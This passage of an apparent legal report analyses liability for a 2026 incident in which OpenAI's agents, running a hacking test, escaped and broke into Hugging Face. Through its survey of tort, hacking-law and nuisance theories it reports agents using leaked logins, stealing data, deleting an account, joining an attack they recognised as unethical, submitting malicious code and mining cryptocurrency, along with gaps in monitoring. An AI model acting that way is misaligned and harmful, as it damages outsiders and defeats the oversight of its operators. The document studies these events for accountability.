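| Hugging Face's time rebuilding servers and replacing credentials | Fair if a court treats the altered servers as damaged property; poor if it sees only an expense |
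| The secrecy of private datasets | Uncertain; courts have divided over similar claims after ordinary data breaches |
| Scott Shambaugh's reputation | Poor; defamation is the usual claim, and it requires a false statement of fact |
| Time spent on AI Village's unwanted emails | Practically none |

Ramakrishnan would fill this gap with a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to create or release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate torts if a human did them. The duty would cover an agent that commits fraud, but not every careless act that costs somebody money. One argument for it is that many leading developers have publicly promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. Ramakrishnan concedes that basing a duty on these promises would stretch existing law,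 because the victims themselves never relied on them.

The idea of measuring an agent's conduct against laws written for people comes from *Law-Following AI*, in which O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to obey the law. Such an agent would refuse to act illegally even to advance the goals of the person it works for. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains that the law would place duties directly on agents without necessarily making them legal persons. Developers would not have to translate each rule into code, because models can already reason about laws written in ordinary language.

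This proposal would not compensate anyone by itself, because an agent has no money. It also depends on agents acting on what they know, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway. The proposal is more useful for setting a standard, because a court that knows which laws an agent should have obeyed can ask whether the developer took reasonable steps to make it obey them.

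### Treating the agent like an employee

An employer must pay for wrongs that an employee commits on the job, even if the employer was careful. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and several scholars would extend it to AI. The company behind an agent would pay whenever the agent did something that would be a tort if a person had done it. This could avoid the rule on financial loss, because that rule mainly limits claims for carelessness, and an agent breaking into a company's systems is more like deliberate wrongdoing.

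An employer must compensate the victim only if the employee's wrong falls within the scope of the job. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an agent that someone sends to buy party supplies and that defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation along the way. An employer would not normally have to pay for such a fraud. The attack on Hugging Face would probably fall within the scope, because the agents were trying to complete their task. The cryptocurrency mining by Alibaba's agent would be harder to include, because it did nothing for the task.

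Vicarious liability also makes courts focus on the agent's faults, when the company's usually matter more. Agents at OpenAI passed exposed logins to one another on a message board, so the agent that found a login was often not the one that used it. A court could spend weeks deciding which of about 700 agents had behaved wrongly without learning whether OpenAI should have noticed the board and stopped the test. Ramakrishnan makes the same point with an example in which one chatbot sees signs that a user is suicidal and another gives that user dangerous information. The company that ran both chatbots may have been careless even if neither chatbot was.

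Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that today's AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so a law that depends on intention might let the companies using them escape liability. They suggest that the law either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold the people who design and use it to a standard of reasonable care. Neither remedy depends on what was going on inside the agent. In their view, nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

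Under this approach, a court hearing a civil claim would ask whether a reasonable company would have let Mythos 5 run as it did. Whether the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation would not matter much. This is a considerable advantage, because Anthropic found it hard to establish the model's beliefs even with full access to it.

The approach has a drawback where the law normally requires proof of knowledge or purpose. Ayres and Balkin would instead hold companies to a standard of reasonable care, so a business could be liable for its agent's innocent mistake even though it would owe nothing for the same mistake by an employee. They reply that the law requires proof of a guilty mind mainly to protect human freedom, especially freedom of speech, and that a program has no freedom to lose. But the rule could also limit the freedom of the people who use the program, who may give up useful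 activities if the law treats carelessness as harshly as intent.

Ramakrishnan rejects the premise that AI agents lack intentions, arguing that an agent which pursues ends in service of its goals has intentions in the sense that matters to the law. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts decide case by case. They list factors for judging when the law should, for a particular purpose, treat an agent's conduct as intentional, without making the agent a legal person.

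Kolt finds agency law, the rules about people who act on behalf of others, only partly helpful because it controls human agents largely through their self-interest. An employee may want a bonus and fear dismissal or prison, but an AI agent does not by default value money or freedom. Building self-interest into AI agents might make things worse, since their interests could then conflict with their users' interests.

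Agency law could even reward operators for supervising their AI agents less, because a person's liability for an agent's torts depends partly on how much control they have over the agent. Kolt would instead place liability on those best able to prevent the harm beforehand and to pay for it afterwards. One existing rule that does help victims makes a person who uses an agent liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent. Kolt would apply a comparable rule to the companies that design and run AI agents.

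It is also not always clear whom an agent works for. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that AI agents have "shadow principals" that existing agency law cannot deal with, and would adapt that law rather than abandon it. This problem hardly arises in OpenAI's July test, where one company trained the model, wrote the task and ran the agents, but it would be common in commercial use, where a business gives the instructions and a developer has already shaped how the agent will carry them out.

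### Treating the model as a defective product

Products liability makes sellers pay for harm their defective products cause, sometimes without proof that anyone was careless. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot is a product.

Products liability would not help Hugging Face much, because it applies to products that a company sells or distributes. OpenAI was running the models in its own test and had never released the main model. Ramakrishnan gives the intrusion as an example of harm that products liability does not cover when a company uses a model internally. If a customer's agent had done the same damage, the victim might have had a claim.

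The doctrine also developed mainly to protect buyers. The test is often whether a product was as safe as consumers would expect, and an agent's users may be happy for it to take a shortcut through somebody else's account. Ramakrishnan draws a comparison with car makers, who often put the safety of passengers well ahead of the safety of pedestrians.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not negligence. In technically complex cases, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume the defect or the causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult.

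Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. Even if companies could claim, the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used professionally, and purely financial loss. The July intrusion also happened too early for the directive to apply. In a future case, an individual whose personal files an agent destroyed could have a claim. Someone whose files were only leaked probably would not, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, and a breach of privacy alone is not enough.

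A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission put forward in 2022, might have done more for businesses because it would have helped victims suing under national fault rules. In some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did, and they could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business must therefore rely on ordinary national law, which varies a good deal. French law, for example, generally allows compensation for purely financial loss more readily than German law does.

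### Paying without fault

Some activities are so dangerous that the law makes people pay for the damage they cause, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a blasting company whose rubble hits somebody and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off a hand. Weil would treat developing the most advanced AI the same way. In the earlier invented example, the developer would then have to pay for the $100,000 of expected loss that remained after it had taken reasonable care. This would give it a reason to run fewer tests or look for cheaper ways to make them safe.

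Ramakrishnan mainly objects that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while other people enjoy many of the benefits. For example, a model that teaches programming well will occasionally teach someone who later uses the skill to steal. A developer that had to pay for every such theft might make the model less helpful to everyone. This is a strong objection to strict liability for misuse, but a weaker one to strict liability for intrusions by a company's own agents, because paying for intrusions would not discourage the company from offering anyone a useful service. It could, however, discourage hacking tests, which are one way society learns what these models can do.

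Strict liability also works badly when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Suppose a developer has $1 billion and might cause $10 billion of harm, and a $15 million precaution would cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $100 million, so the developer should take it. Under strict liability, the developer can't lose more than its $1 billion, so the precaution saves it only 1% of that, or $10 million, and it has no financial reason to spend the $15 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so the precaution saves it 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million, which is more than the precaution costs.

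In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil starts from the view that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil would therefore collect some of the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases where the company had also risked something much worse. Punitive damages go beyond the victim's actual loss. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one way of running agents has a 10% chance of causing a minor intrusion and a 0.001% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million. If a court added $100 million to the damages for the minor intrusion, the company would have a 10% chance of paying it, so its expected cost would also be $10 million. In this simplified example, the added damages make the company bear the expected cost of a disaster that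 nobody could pay for afterwards.

Weil accepts that the method would do little to deter a catastrophe that smaller accidents are unlikely to precede. A company might also suppress the small accidents without doing much about the large risk. In a discussion of his paper *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the small harm and the large risk are connected.

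A court would struggle to make that judgement about the attack on Hugging Face. The attack shows that many agents can cooperate in a serious intrusion without a person telling them to, which is at least relevant to larger risks. But nobody can say whether the chance of a catastrophe was one in a hundred thousand or one in a hundred million, and the punitive damages would be a thousand times larger in the first case.

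### Dividing the bill

Several parties may share fault for the same loss. The developer trained the model, the operator chose the task and the safeguards, and a contractor may have built the test. The victim may have left a password where anyone could find it.

OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, so no other party obviously shares the blame. In the UK test, the AI Security Institute was the operator and chose the safeguards, while Anthropic had trained the model that did most of the harm. The institute was better placed than Anthropic to prevent harm in that test, but Anthropic could do more to reduce the danger across all tests. Kolt's approach would take both into account.

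A testing contractor may have been able to prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else. Meta says that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of its models internet access, and Irregular had also built the exercises in Anthropic's four incidents. A victim could sue both the developer and the contractor, and each could then bring claims against the other, much as a shop that compensates a customer for a faulty product can pursue the manufacturer. Ramakrishnan thinks contractors should be liable when their failures are serious enough, but suggests that ordinary carelessness might not be enough, and that non-profit safety testers could perhaps have complete immunity. Limiting liability in this way would preserve the supply of outside testers. It would also leave developers to pay more of the compensation, and they can choose a better contractor or check its work.

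Hand devised his formula to judge a victim, the owner of the sunken barge, who was claiming compensation. Hand reduced the award because the owner's employee had been absent for most of a day when he could have raised the alarm. The same reasoning could count against the Modal customer, whose application required no password. Adding a password takes almost no effort, so even a small risk would have justified one. Hugging Face might also bring a claim against the customer, because the agents used the customer's open container as a base for their attack.

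Most American states reduce a careless victim's compensation in proportion to its share of the fault. Suppose a jury values a loss at $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 25% to the contractor and 15% to the victim. The victim can recover $850,000. In California, if the loss is economic, the victim can collect the full $850,000 from either defendant, and the defendant that pays can then seek a contribution from the other. This protects the victim if the contractor has few assets.

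Weak security should not shift too much of the blame to the victim. Exposing a login by mistake does not invite anyone to use it, and courts have traditionally refused to reduce compensation for a deliberate wrong because the victim was careless. The missing password might therefore make no difference to the Modal customer's own claim if a court treated the agents' break-in as deliberate, but it could considerably reduce the customer's compensation if the court found only that OpenAI was careless.

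### Insurance

An insured victim may not need to establish who is liable before getting some money. A cyber policy typically pays for investigating a break-in and restoring systems, and the insurer can then decide whether to pursue whoever was responsible. *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company* (Garlick, 2026) quotes insurance broker Ed Ventham as saying that most cyber policies already cover security incidents involving AI when businesses use language models in their own systems. To the victim, a break-in by somebody else's agent looks much like any other break-in. But Garlick also mentions an industry concern that AI attackers may fall outside the definition of a hacker in existing policies, so a victim should check whether its policy covers intruders that aren't people.

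The operator's own insurance may be less dependable. Philip James, a lawyer whom Garlick also quotes, sees a trend towards covering AI that has some human oversight. He expects fully autonomous agents to be harder to insure unless their operators have given them very detailed instructions on what to do and not do. Insurers that follow this trend will give operators a reason to supervise their agents, whereas Kolt fears that agency law will discourage supervision. But if an operator ignores this incentive, victims will be worse off, because the least supervised agents will also be the uninsured ones.

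If the operator is an individual running an agent at home, like the unknown person behind MJ Rathbun, a court might find them plainly at fault and the victim might still be unable to recover much money. This is hardly a concern when the operator is OpenAI.

### What Hugging Face asked for instead

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to sue. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that in July he publicly demanded that OpenAI release the full records of what the agents had done, so that researchers could study them, and commit $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither demand when the article appeared. It later shared some records with METR and published its own technical report, but this was far less than the full public release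 Delangue had demanded.

Delangue has not explained the choice in legal terms, but a lawsuit would have had drawbacks. Much of Hugging Face's loss may count as purely financial, and OpenAI would have had good reason to examine Hugging Face's own security in court. No plausible award for rebuilding servers would have approached $100 million. But a plaintiff would most want the records from a lawsuit, because they show what OpenAI could have noticed and when.

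The Next Web suggests that what OpenAI owes depends on how one describes the attack. If an AI system escaped on its own, the whole industry has a new problem and a large fund makes sense. If an engineer set up the test badly, OpenAI made one mistake and owes an apology. In a negligence case, however, the second description would cost OpenAI more, because a plaintiff could point to an easy precaution that somebody failed to take.

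Neither demand would compensate the other victims. The computing power would go to people building defences. The owner of the storage account, the Modal customer and the users whose logins the agents used would still have to bring their own claims. These victims are likely to have smaller losses than Hugging Face and less money to spend on lawyers.

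## Applying hacking law and public enforcement

Negligence law may leave a hacked company without compensation because its loss is only financial. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue for financial losses, including the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring systems. But Congress wrote it for people who break into computers on purpose, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted an agent to enter an outsider's system.

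### What the federal statute requires

The Act's most basic offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The attack on Hugging Face clearly meets most of the elements of this offence.

| Element | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| A person | OpenAI qualifies, because the Act covers companies; an agent almost certainly does not |
| Accesses a computer | The agents did; whether OpenAI did so through them is unsettled |
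| Intentionally | The agents acted deliberately; no public evidence shows that an employee meant them to |
| Without authorisation | Clear |
| A protected computer | Clear, since this covers practically any computer connected to the internet |
| Obtains information | Clear: private code, keys and datasets |

These elements are hard to meet here because a single defendant must meet all of them. The agents set out to get into Hugging Face, but they are not legal persons, and OpenAI apparently did not mean to get in.

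The Act defines a person to include any "legal or other entity", and a prosecutor might argue that an agent is an "other entity". This would achieve little, because a court cannot usefully fine or imprison an agent, and a finding that the agent broke the law would not show that OpenAI took part in the offense.

Prosecutors can also treat an agent as a tool. Someone who tells an agent to break into a competitor's computers has broken into them, much as if they had typed the commands themselves. Federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to commit a crime. Both rules work well when someone misuses an agent, but they require a person who wanted the break-in.

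Some lawyers think recklessness, the legal term for consciously taking an unjustified risk, could fill the gap. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a provision on intruders who recklessly cause damage could cover a developer who runs a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet.

The theory has a weak point, because in this provision only the damage may be reckless. The defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. The neighbouring provisions do not solve the problem:

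| Provision | What the defendant must do on purpose | Fault required for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program, code or command | Intent |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Access a computer without authorisation | None |

A developer that recklessly releases its agents, without wanting them to enter anyone's computer, does not clearly fall under any of the three. Damage would be easier to prove in some incidents than in others. The Act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, which plainly covers Opus 4.7's deletion of the user account. Copying a private dataset fits that definition less well, although the victim's costs of responding to the theft can still count as loss.

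A victim who sues has to prove the same elements as a prosecutor, but only has to show that each is more likely than not. The usual route also requires at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Hugging Face would easily meet that threshold, but the owner of the storage account might not if the clean-up took only an afternoon. The Act also rules out civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, and OpenAI could argue that this bars complaints about a badly trained model or a badly built test. Victims generally have two years to sue, so those harmed in July 2026 who learned of it promptly have until the summer of 2028.

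### The 1988 worm

Security writer Bruce Schneier has compared the Hugging Face attack with the Morris worm, which led to an early appeal court ruling on the CFAA. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the internet. He wanted to show the computers' weak security, not to damage them, and had included a check to stop copies from piling up. But he misjudged how fast the program would spread, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for removing it, but the instructions arrived too late because the network was so clogged. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

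A jury convicted Morris, who argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended to cause damage as well as to gain access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court in New York disagreed, holding that "intentionally" applied only to the access. That left in place his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but the parts about intruders who cause damage recklessly or without fault still require intent only for the access.

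The case rules out several defences a developer might try. Morris was convicted even though he did not choose each victim, direct the program after releasing it or want the harm that followed. He also argued that, because he had accounts on some of the computers, his access was at worst excessive, not unauthorised. The court replied that the program had used features of those computers in ways unrelated to their intended function. That reasoning could matter when an agent uses a public service as a relay, though courts have since adopted narrower views of what counts as unauthorised access.

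But Morris designed the program to enter other people's computers, so the cases look quite different in what the people involved intended.

| Case | What people did deliberately | Did they mean software to enter outsiders' computers? | Did they mean to cause damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Released a program that spread by itself | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Ran agents on a hacking test | No | No |
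| Anthropic's four incidents | Told models to attack fictional targets, believing they had no internet access | No | No |
| UK AISI's test | Left internet access on so that agents could download tools | Only to use public sites normally | No |

If Morris had been studying the worm on a sealed network and it had escaped through a faulty connection, the court's reasoning would not have supported his conviction. Schneier's comparison is a good warning about releasing software that its makers cannot control. It is less useful as a legal precedent, because Morris intended his worm to enter other people's computers and that intent is missing in the OpenAI case.

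The same applies to the other case Cohen and colleagues offer as guidance. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had damaged a customer's car. Porsche had not meant to cause the damage, but it had meant to send the update.

### Could OpenAI have known?

A prosecutor could try to prove intent through what OpenAI's staff knew. American law treats wilful blindness as knowledge, so people cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Court said recklessness was not enough.

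Some evidence supports this argument. Staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May, and in late June they advised that a suspicious run did not need to stop. According to one of the lawsuits against OpenAI, the company took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents reached Hugging Face's live systems four days later.

These facts would help prove negligence, and perhaps recklessness. They are weaker evidence of wilful blindness, because staff could have believed agents might reach the internet without believing they would probably break into another company. Failing to follow up on a warning is also different from deliberately avoiding the truth. Internal messages could change this assessment, but OpenAI has not published most of them.

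It is also unclear whether a court could combine what different teams knew. In a 1987 banking case, a federal appeals court in Boston held that a company's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee knows all of it. Other courts have been reluctant to piece together a company's intent in the same way. If one team at OpenAI knew about the message board and another knew that agents could reach the internet, the company arguably knew both facts, but that would not show that anyone meant the agents to attack somebody.

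Repeated incidents make it harder for a developer to plead ignorance. In its first search, Anthropic found three separate incidents in roughly 141,000 hacking tests. If incidents occur independently, a developer that ran the same number of tests again under the same conditions would have about a 95% chance of causing at least one more. But the law does not usually treat statistical knowledge as intent. A construction company may know that a large enough project will probably injure a worker, but it does not intend the injury. The argument for intent would be stronger against a developer that knew its agents kept going to one company for help and ran the same tasks again with no new safeguards.

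The agents' reasoning may be the most tempting evidence of knowledge, since some of them wrote that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The law attributes to a company what its employees know while doing their jobs, and a court could extend this rule to attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI. No American court has done so. It would be a much bigger step in a criminal case than in a civil one, because the court would be convicting a company based on knowledge that no human had.

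Prosecutors have reportedly doubted whether they could bring criminal charges, understandably, since they would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. But political pressure for charges has grown. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order cannot change what the CFAA requires prosecutors to prove.

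Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented assessment can help rebut a charge of recklessness. This is sensible advice, and the record will help a developer that identified a danger and dealt with it. If the developer went ahead without dealing with the danger, the same record will hurt its defense by showing that it knew about the risk.

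### Reckless release under British law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has much the same gap. Its basic offence applies to anyone who makes a computer perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and they know it. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so someone who released a program like Morris's could be guilty without having a specific victim in mind, but only if they intended some access and knew it was unauthorised.

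A more serious offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or its data. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, and doing an act includes causing it to be done, which could cover an operator acting through an agent. In 2015 Parliament added an offence covering serious damage to, for example, human welfare, the economy or national security, and recklessness about the damage is again enough. But both offences require the defendant to know that the act is unauthorised. Someone who recklessly releases an agent without knowing that it will do anything unauthorised is therefore hard to convict, and lawyers have identified this as a gap.

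In a test where the AI Security Institute chose to leave internet access on, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's project. If a private British company had done the same thing, a prosecutor would have to show that someone there knew the agent would act without permission, not just that they should have foreseen it. Because the maintainer rejected the code, there would also be little impairment to prosecute.

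Parliament could close the gap by making it a crime to run an agent while consciously ignoring a serious risk that it will break into other people's systems. The main argument for this is that an operator can currently take such a risk repeatedly without committing an offence. The burden would fall largely on security testers, who already complain that the Act gives them no clear defence for legitimate research. Excusing operators who had taken reasonable containment measures would reduce this problem, but juries would then have to decide which measures are reasonable in a field that changes every few months.

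### When the user agrees and the site refuses

In the cases so far, no one entitled to give permission had given it. Commercial agents raise a different question, because a customer may let an agent use their account on a site whose owner has banned the agent.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* was a dispute over an agent made by Perplexity, an AI search company, that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things there. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's equivalent. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. The judge found that Perplexity probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's.

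An older case seemed to support Amazon. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against Power Ventures, a company that had accessed Facebook accounts with the users' consent. The court held that this consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out.

On 4 August 2026, however, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers at all, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the user is the one who accesses a site through such an agent. The judges also said a ban would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts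 Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The appeal concerned only a temporary order, so the ruling did not finally decide Amazon's claims.

For now, a site owner in the western states cannot rely on federal hacking law to keep out an agent whose user has a valid account. Rijo says no statute lets retailers and publishers bar this traffic, but that may be too broad, because a preliminary ruling on hacking claims does not affect other laws. Amazon can still close a customer's account for breaking its terms, and it can try to block the agent by technical means.

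The reasoning may also affect intrusions that no one ordered, though it is not obvious whom it would favor. If the user is the one who accesses a site through an agent, then OpenAI was the equivalent of the user in its July test, because it set the agents running. That would help fill one row of the first table. But a court could easily decline to extend the reasoning, because no one told OpenAI's agents to go to Hugging Face, whereas a shopper tells the agent to go to Amazon. The reasoning could also work against customers in ordinary commercial use. If a firm's bookkeeping agent uses a stranger's login, the developer could argue that the firm accessed the account, even though the firm knew nothing about it and the developer had trained the agent.

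A user's consent can let an agent into that user's own account, but not into anyone else's. The Hugging Face users whose logins leaked had not consented.

### A lawsuit from a group that nobody hacked

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), did so on 29 September 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing.

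LASST relies on California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code. It fits the case better than the CFAA in one respect, because it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes [it] to be accessed". LASST would need to show that OpenAI caused the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, not that OpenAI entered them itself. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data without permission and introduced harmful code.

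The word "knowingly" remains a problem. The complaint responds by alleging that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which stops OpenAI from pleading in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew.

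Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue directly under section 502, and LASST is neither. It therefore uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that are unfair or that are unlawful under another statute. Since voters narrowed this law in 2004, private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice.

LASST says it lost staff time by diverting dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack. It says it has given three such briefings. A good precedent for this theory is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court held that an association of doctors could sue an insurer after spending 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to the insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count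 as a loss.

OpenAI could reply that the doctors' association was responding to a policy that directly affected its members, while LASST chose to take an interest in a break-in against somebody else. Explaining the dangers of new technology is also arguably what LASST already does, so the attack may have changed the subject of its work but caused it no loss. Under *Aetna*, LASST could answer that its staff would otherwise have been working on something else. The group would probably have had a harder time in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation can't create standing just by spending money to oppose something.

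*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, or causing them to be accessed, including through agents. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the July attack while it was happening, this order would not have forbidden it. LASST also wants to stop OpenAI from knowingly using unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. This second request is more useful because a judge could apply it to the decision to run a dangerous test, which OpenAI certainly made knowingly.

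This second request depends on the claim that OpenAI's conduct was unfair, whether or not it was hacking. LASST argues that OpenAI makes risky decisions and leaves others to bear the consequences, which economists call an externality. The complaint contrasts this with a letter in which OpenAI and other companies urged organisations to improve their cyber defences. The unfairness claim avoids the problem of intent, but its prospects are hard to judge because California courts have never agreed on one test for unfairness. OpenAI can also argue that the danger has passed because it has changed its monitoring. LASST replies that agents also attacked other targets and will probably get out again.

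OpenAI told the press that the Hugging Face episode was "a serious incident" and that the lawsuit was "completely without merit", without explaining which part of the claim it thinks is wrong. Its most likely objections concern standing and knowledge.

### California's case

The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a separate lawsuit in the same court on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. His case does not depend on proving that the company hacked anyone.

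A public nuisance is a condition, such as factory smoke, that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of many people at once. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards and tested them in an environment it did not properly monitor. The state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments.

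In 2017 a state appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment that California had won on this theory against companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was harmful. The state similarly says that OpenAI knew about a danger and exposed the public to it. But the lead paint was still on the walls of many thousands of homes and could be removed. The break-in at Hugging Face ended after two and a half days and harmed mainly one company, whose servers are private property.

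California therefore needs to show a continuing danger to the public, which makes the other incidents important. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists several from the complaint, at the code library RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents allegedly also took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says that some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. The complaint's count of more than 80 losses of control also supports the state's case, although some of those incidents may not have harmed any outsider.

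The state also raises the possibility of attacks on power grids, hospitals, emergency services and banks, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. None of the incidents described so far damaged any of these. A judge can act against a threatened nuisance, but will want the state to show more than that the worst outcome is conceivable.

The deception claim may be easier to win. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, even as it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If OpenAI made specific promises about monitoring that were untrue when it made them, the state does not have to show that anyone intended an intrusion or that a particular person relied on the promises. OpenAI could answer that its statements described general aims, or that it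 did monitor its models but the monitoring failed. The result will depend on the wording and date of each statement.

The complaint's account of how OpenAI discovered the attack looks too simple. It says OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face after finding the stolen credentials, and the reply revealed the connection. OpenAI still learned of the intrusion a week late, but partly through its own investigation.

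The state has better remedies available than LASST does. It is seeking an order to end the nuisance, an injunction, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, and disgorgement (giving up money made through wrongdoing). The complaint's title lists penalties and other court orders, not damages, although Barmann describes the suit as seeking monetary damages. The penalties and disgorged money would not go to the account holders whose logins the agents used.

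The size of the penalties depends mostly on what counts as one violation. Eighty incidents at $2,500 each would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If a court counted each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, the total would be $44 million. Counting misleading statements by how many people received them could produce far more, so the total would probably depend more on what OpenAI told the public than on what its agents did. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications.

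OpenAI complains that the state has singled it out, and says that it takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general on industry safety standards. The complaint is a weak legal defence, since a company cannot usually excuse a violation by pointing to competitors that have done the same. It is slightly stronger against the nuisance claim, because a court has to decide whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable, and common practice is some evidence of what is reasonable.

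No reported ruling had addressed the claims in either suit by early December, so the complaints' claims about what OpenAI knew remain allegations, except where OpenAI or independent investigators have confirmed them. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI may not formally answer the state until mid-December or later.

### Other lawsuits and investigations

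Four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, had filed a broader case in the same court on 12 November, four days before California filed its own. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, and Whitmer of LASST was among their lawyers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack and adds smaller incidents, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to break into a university's digital library.

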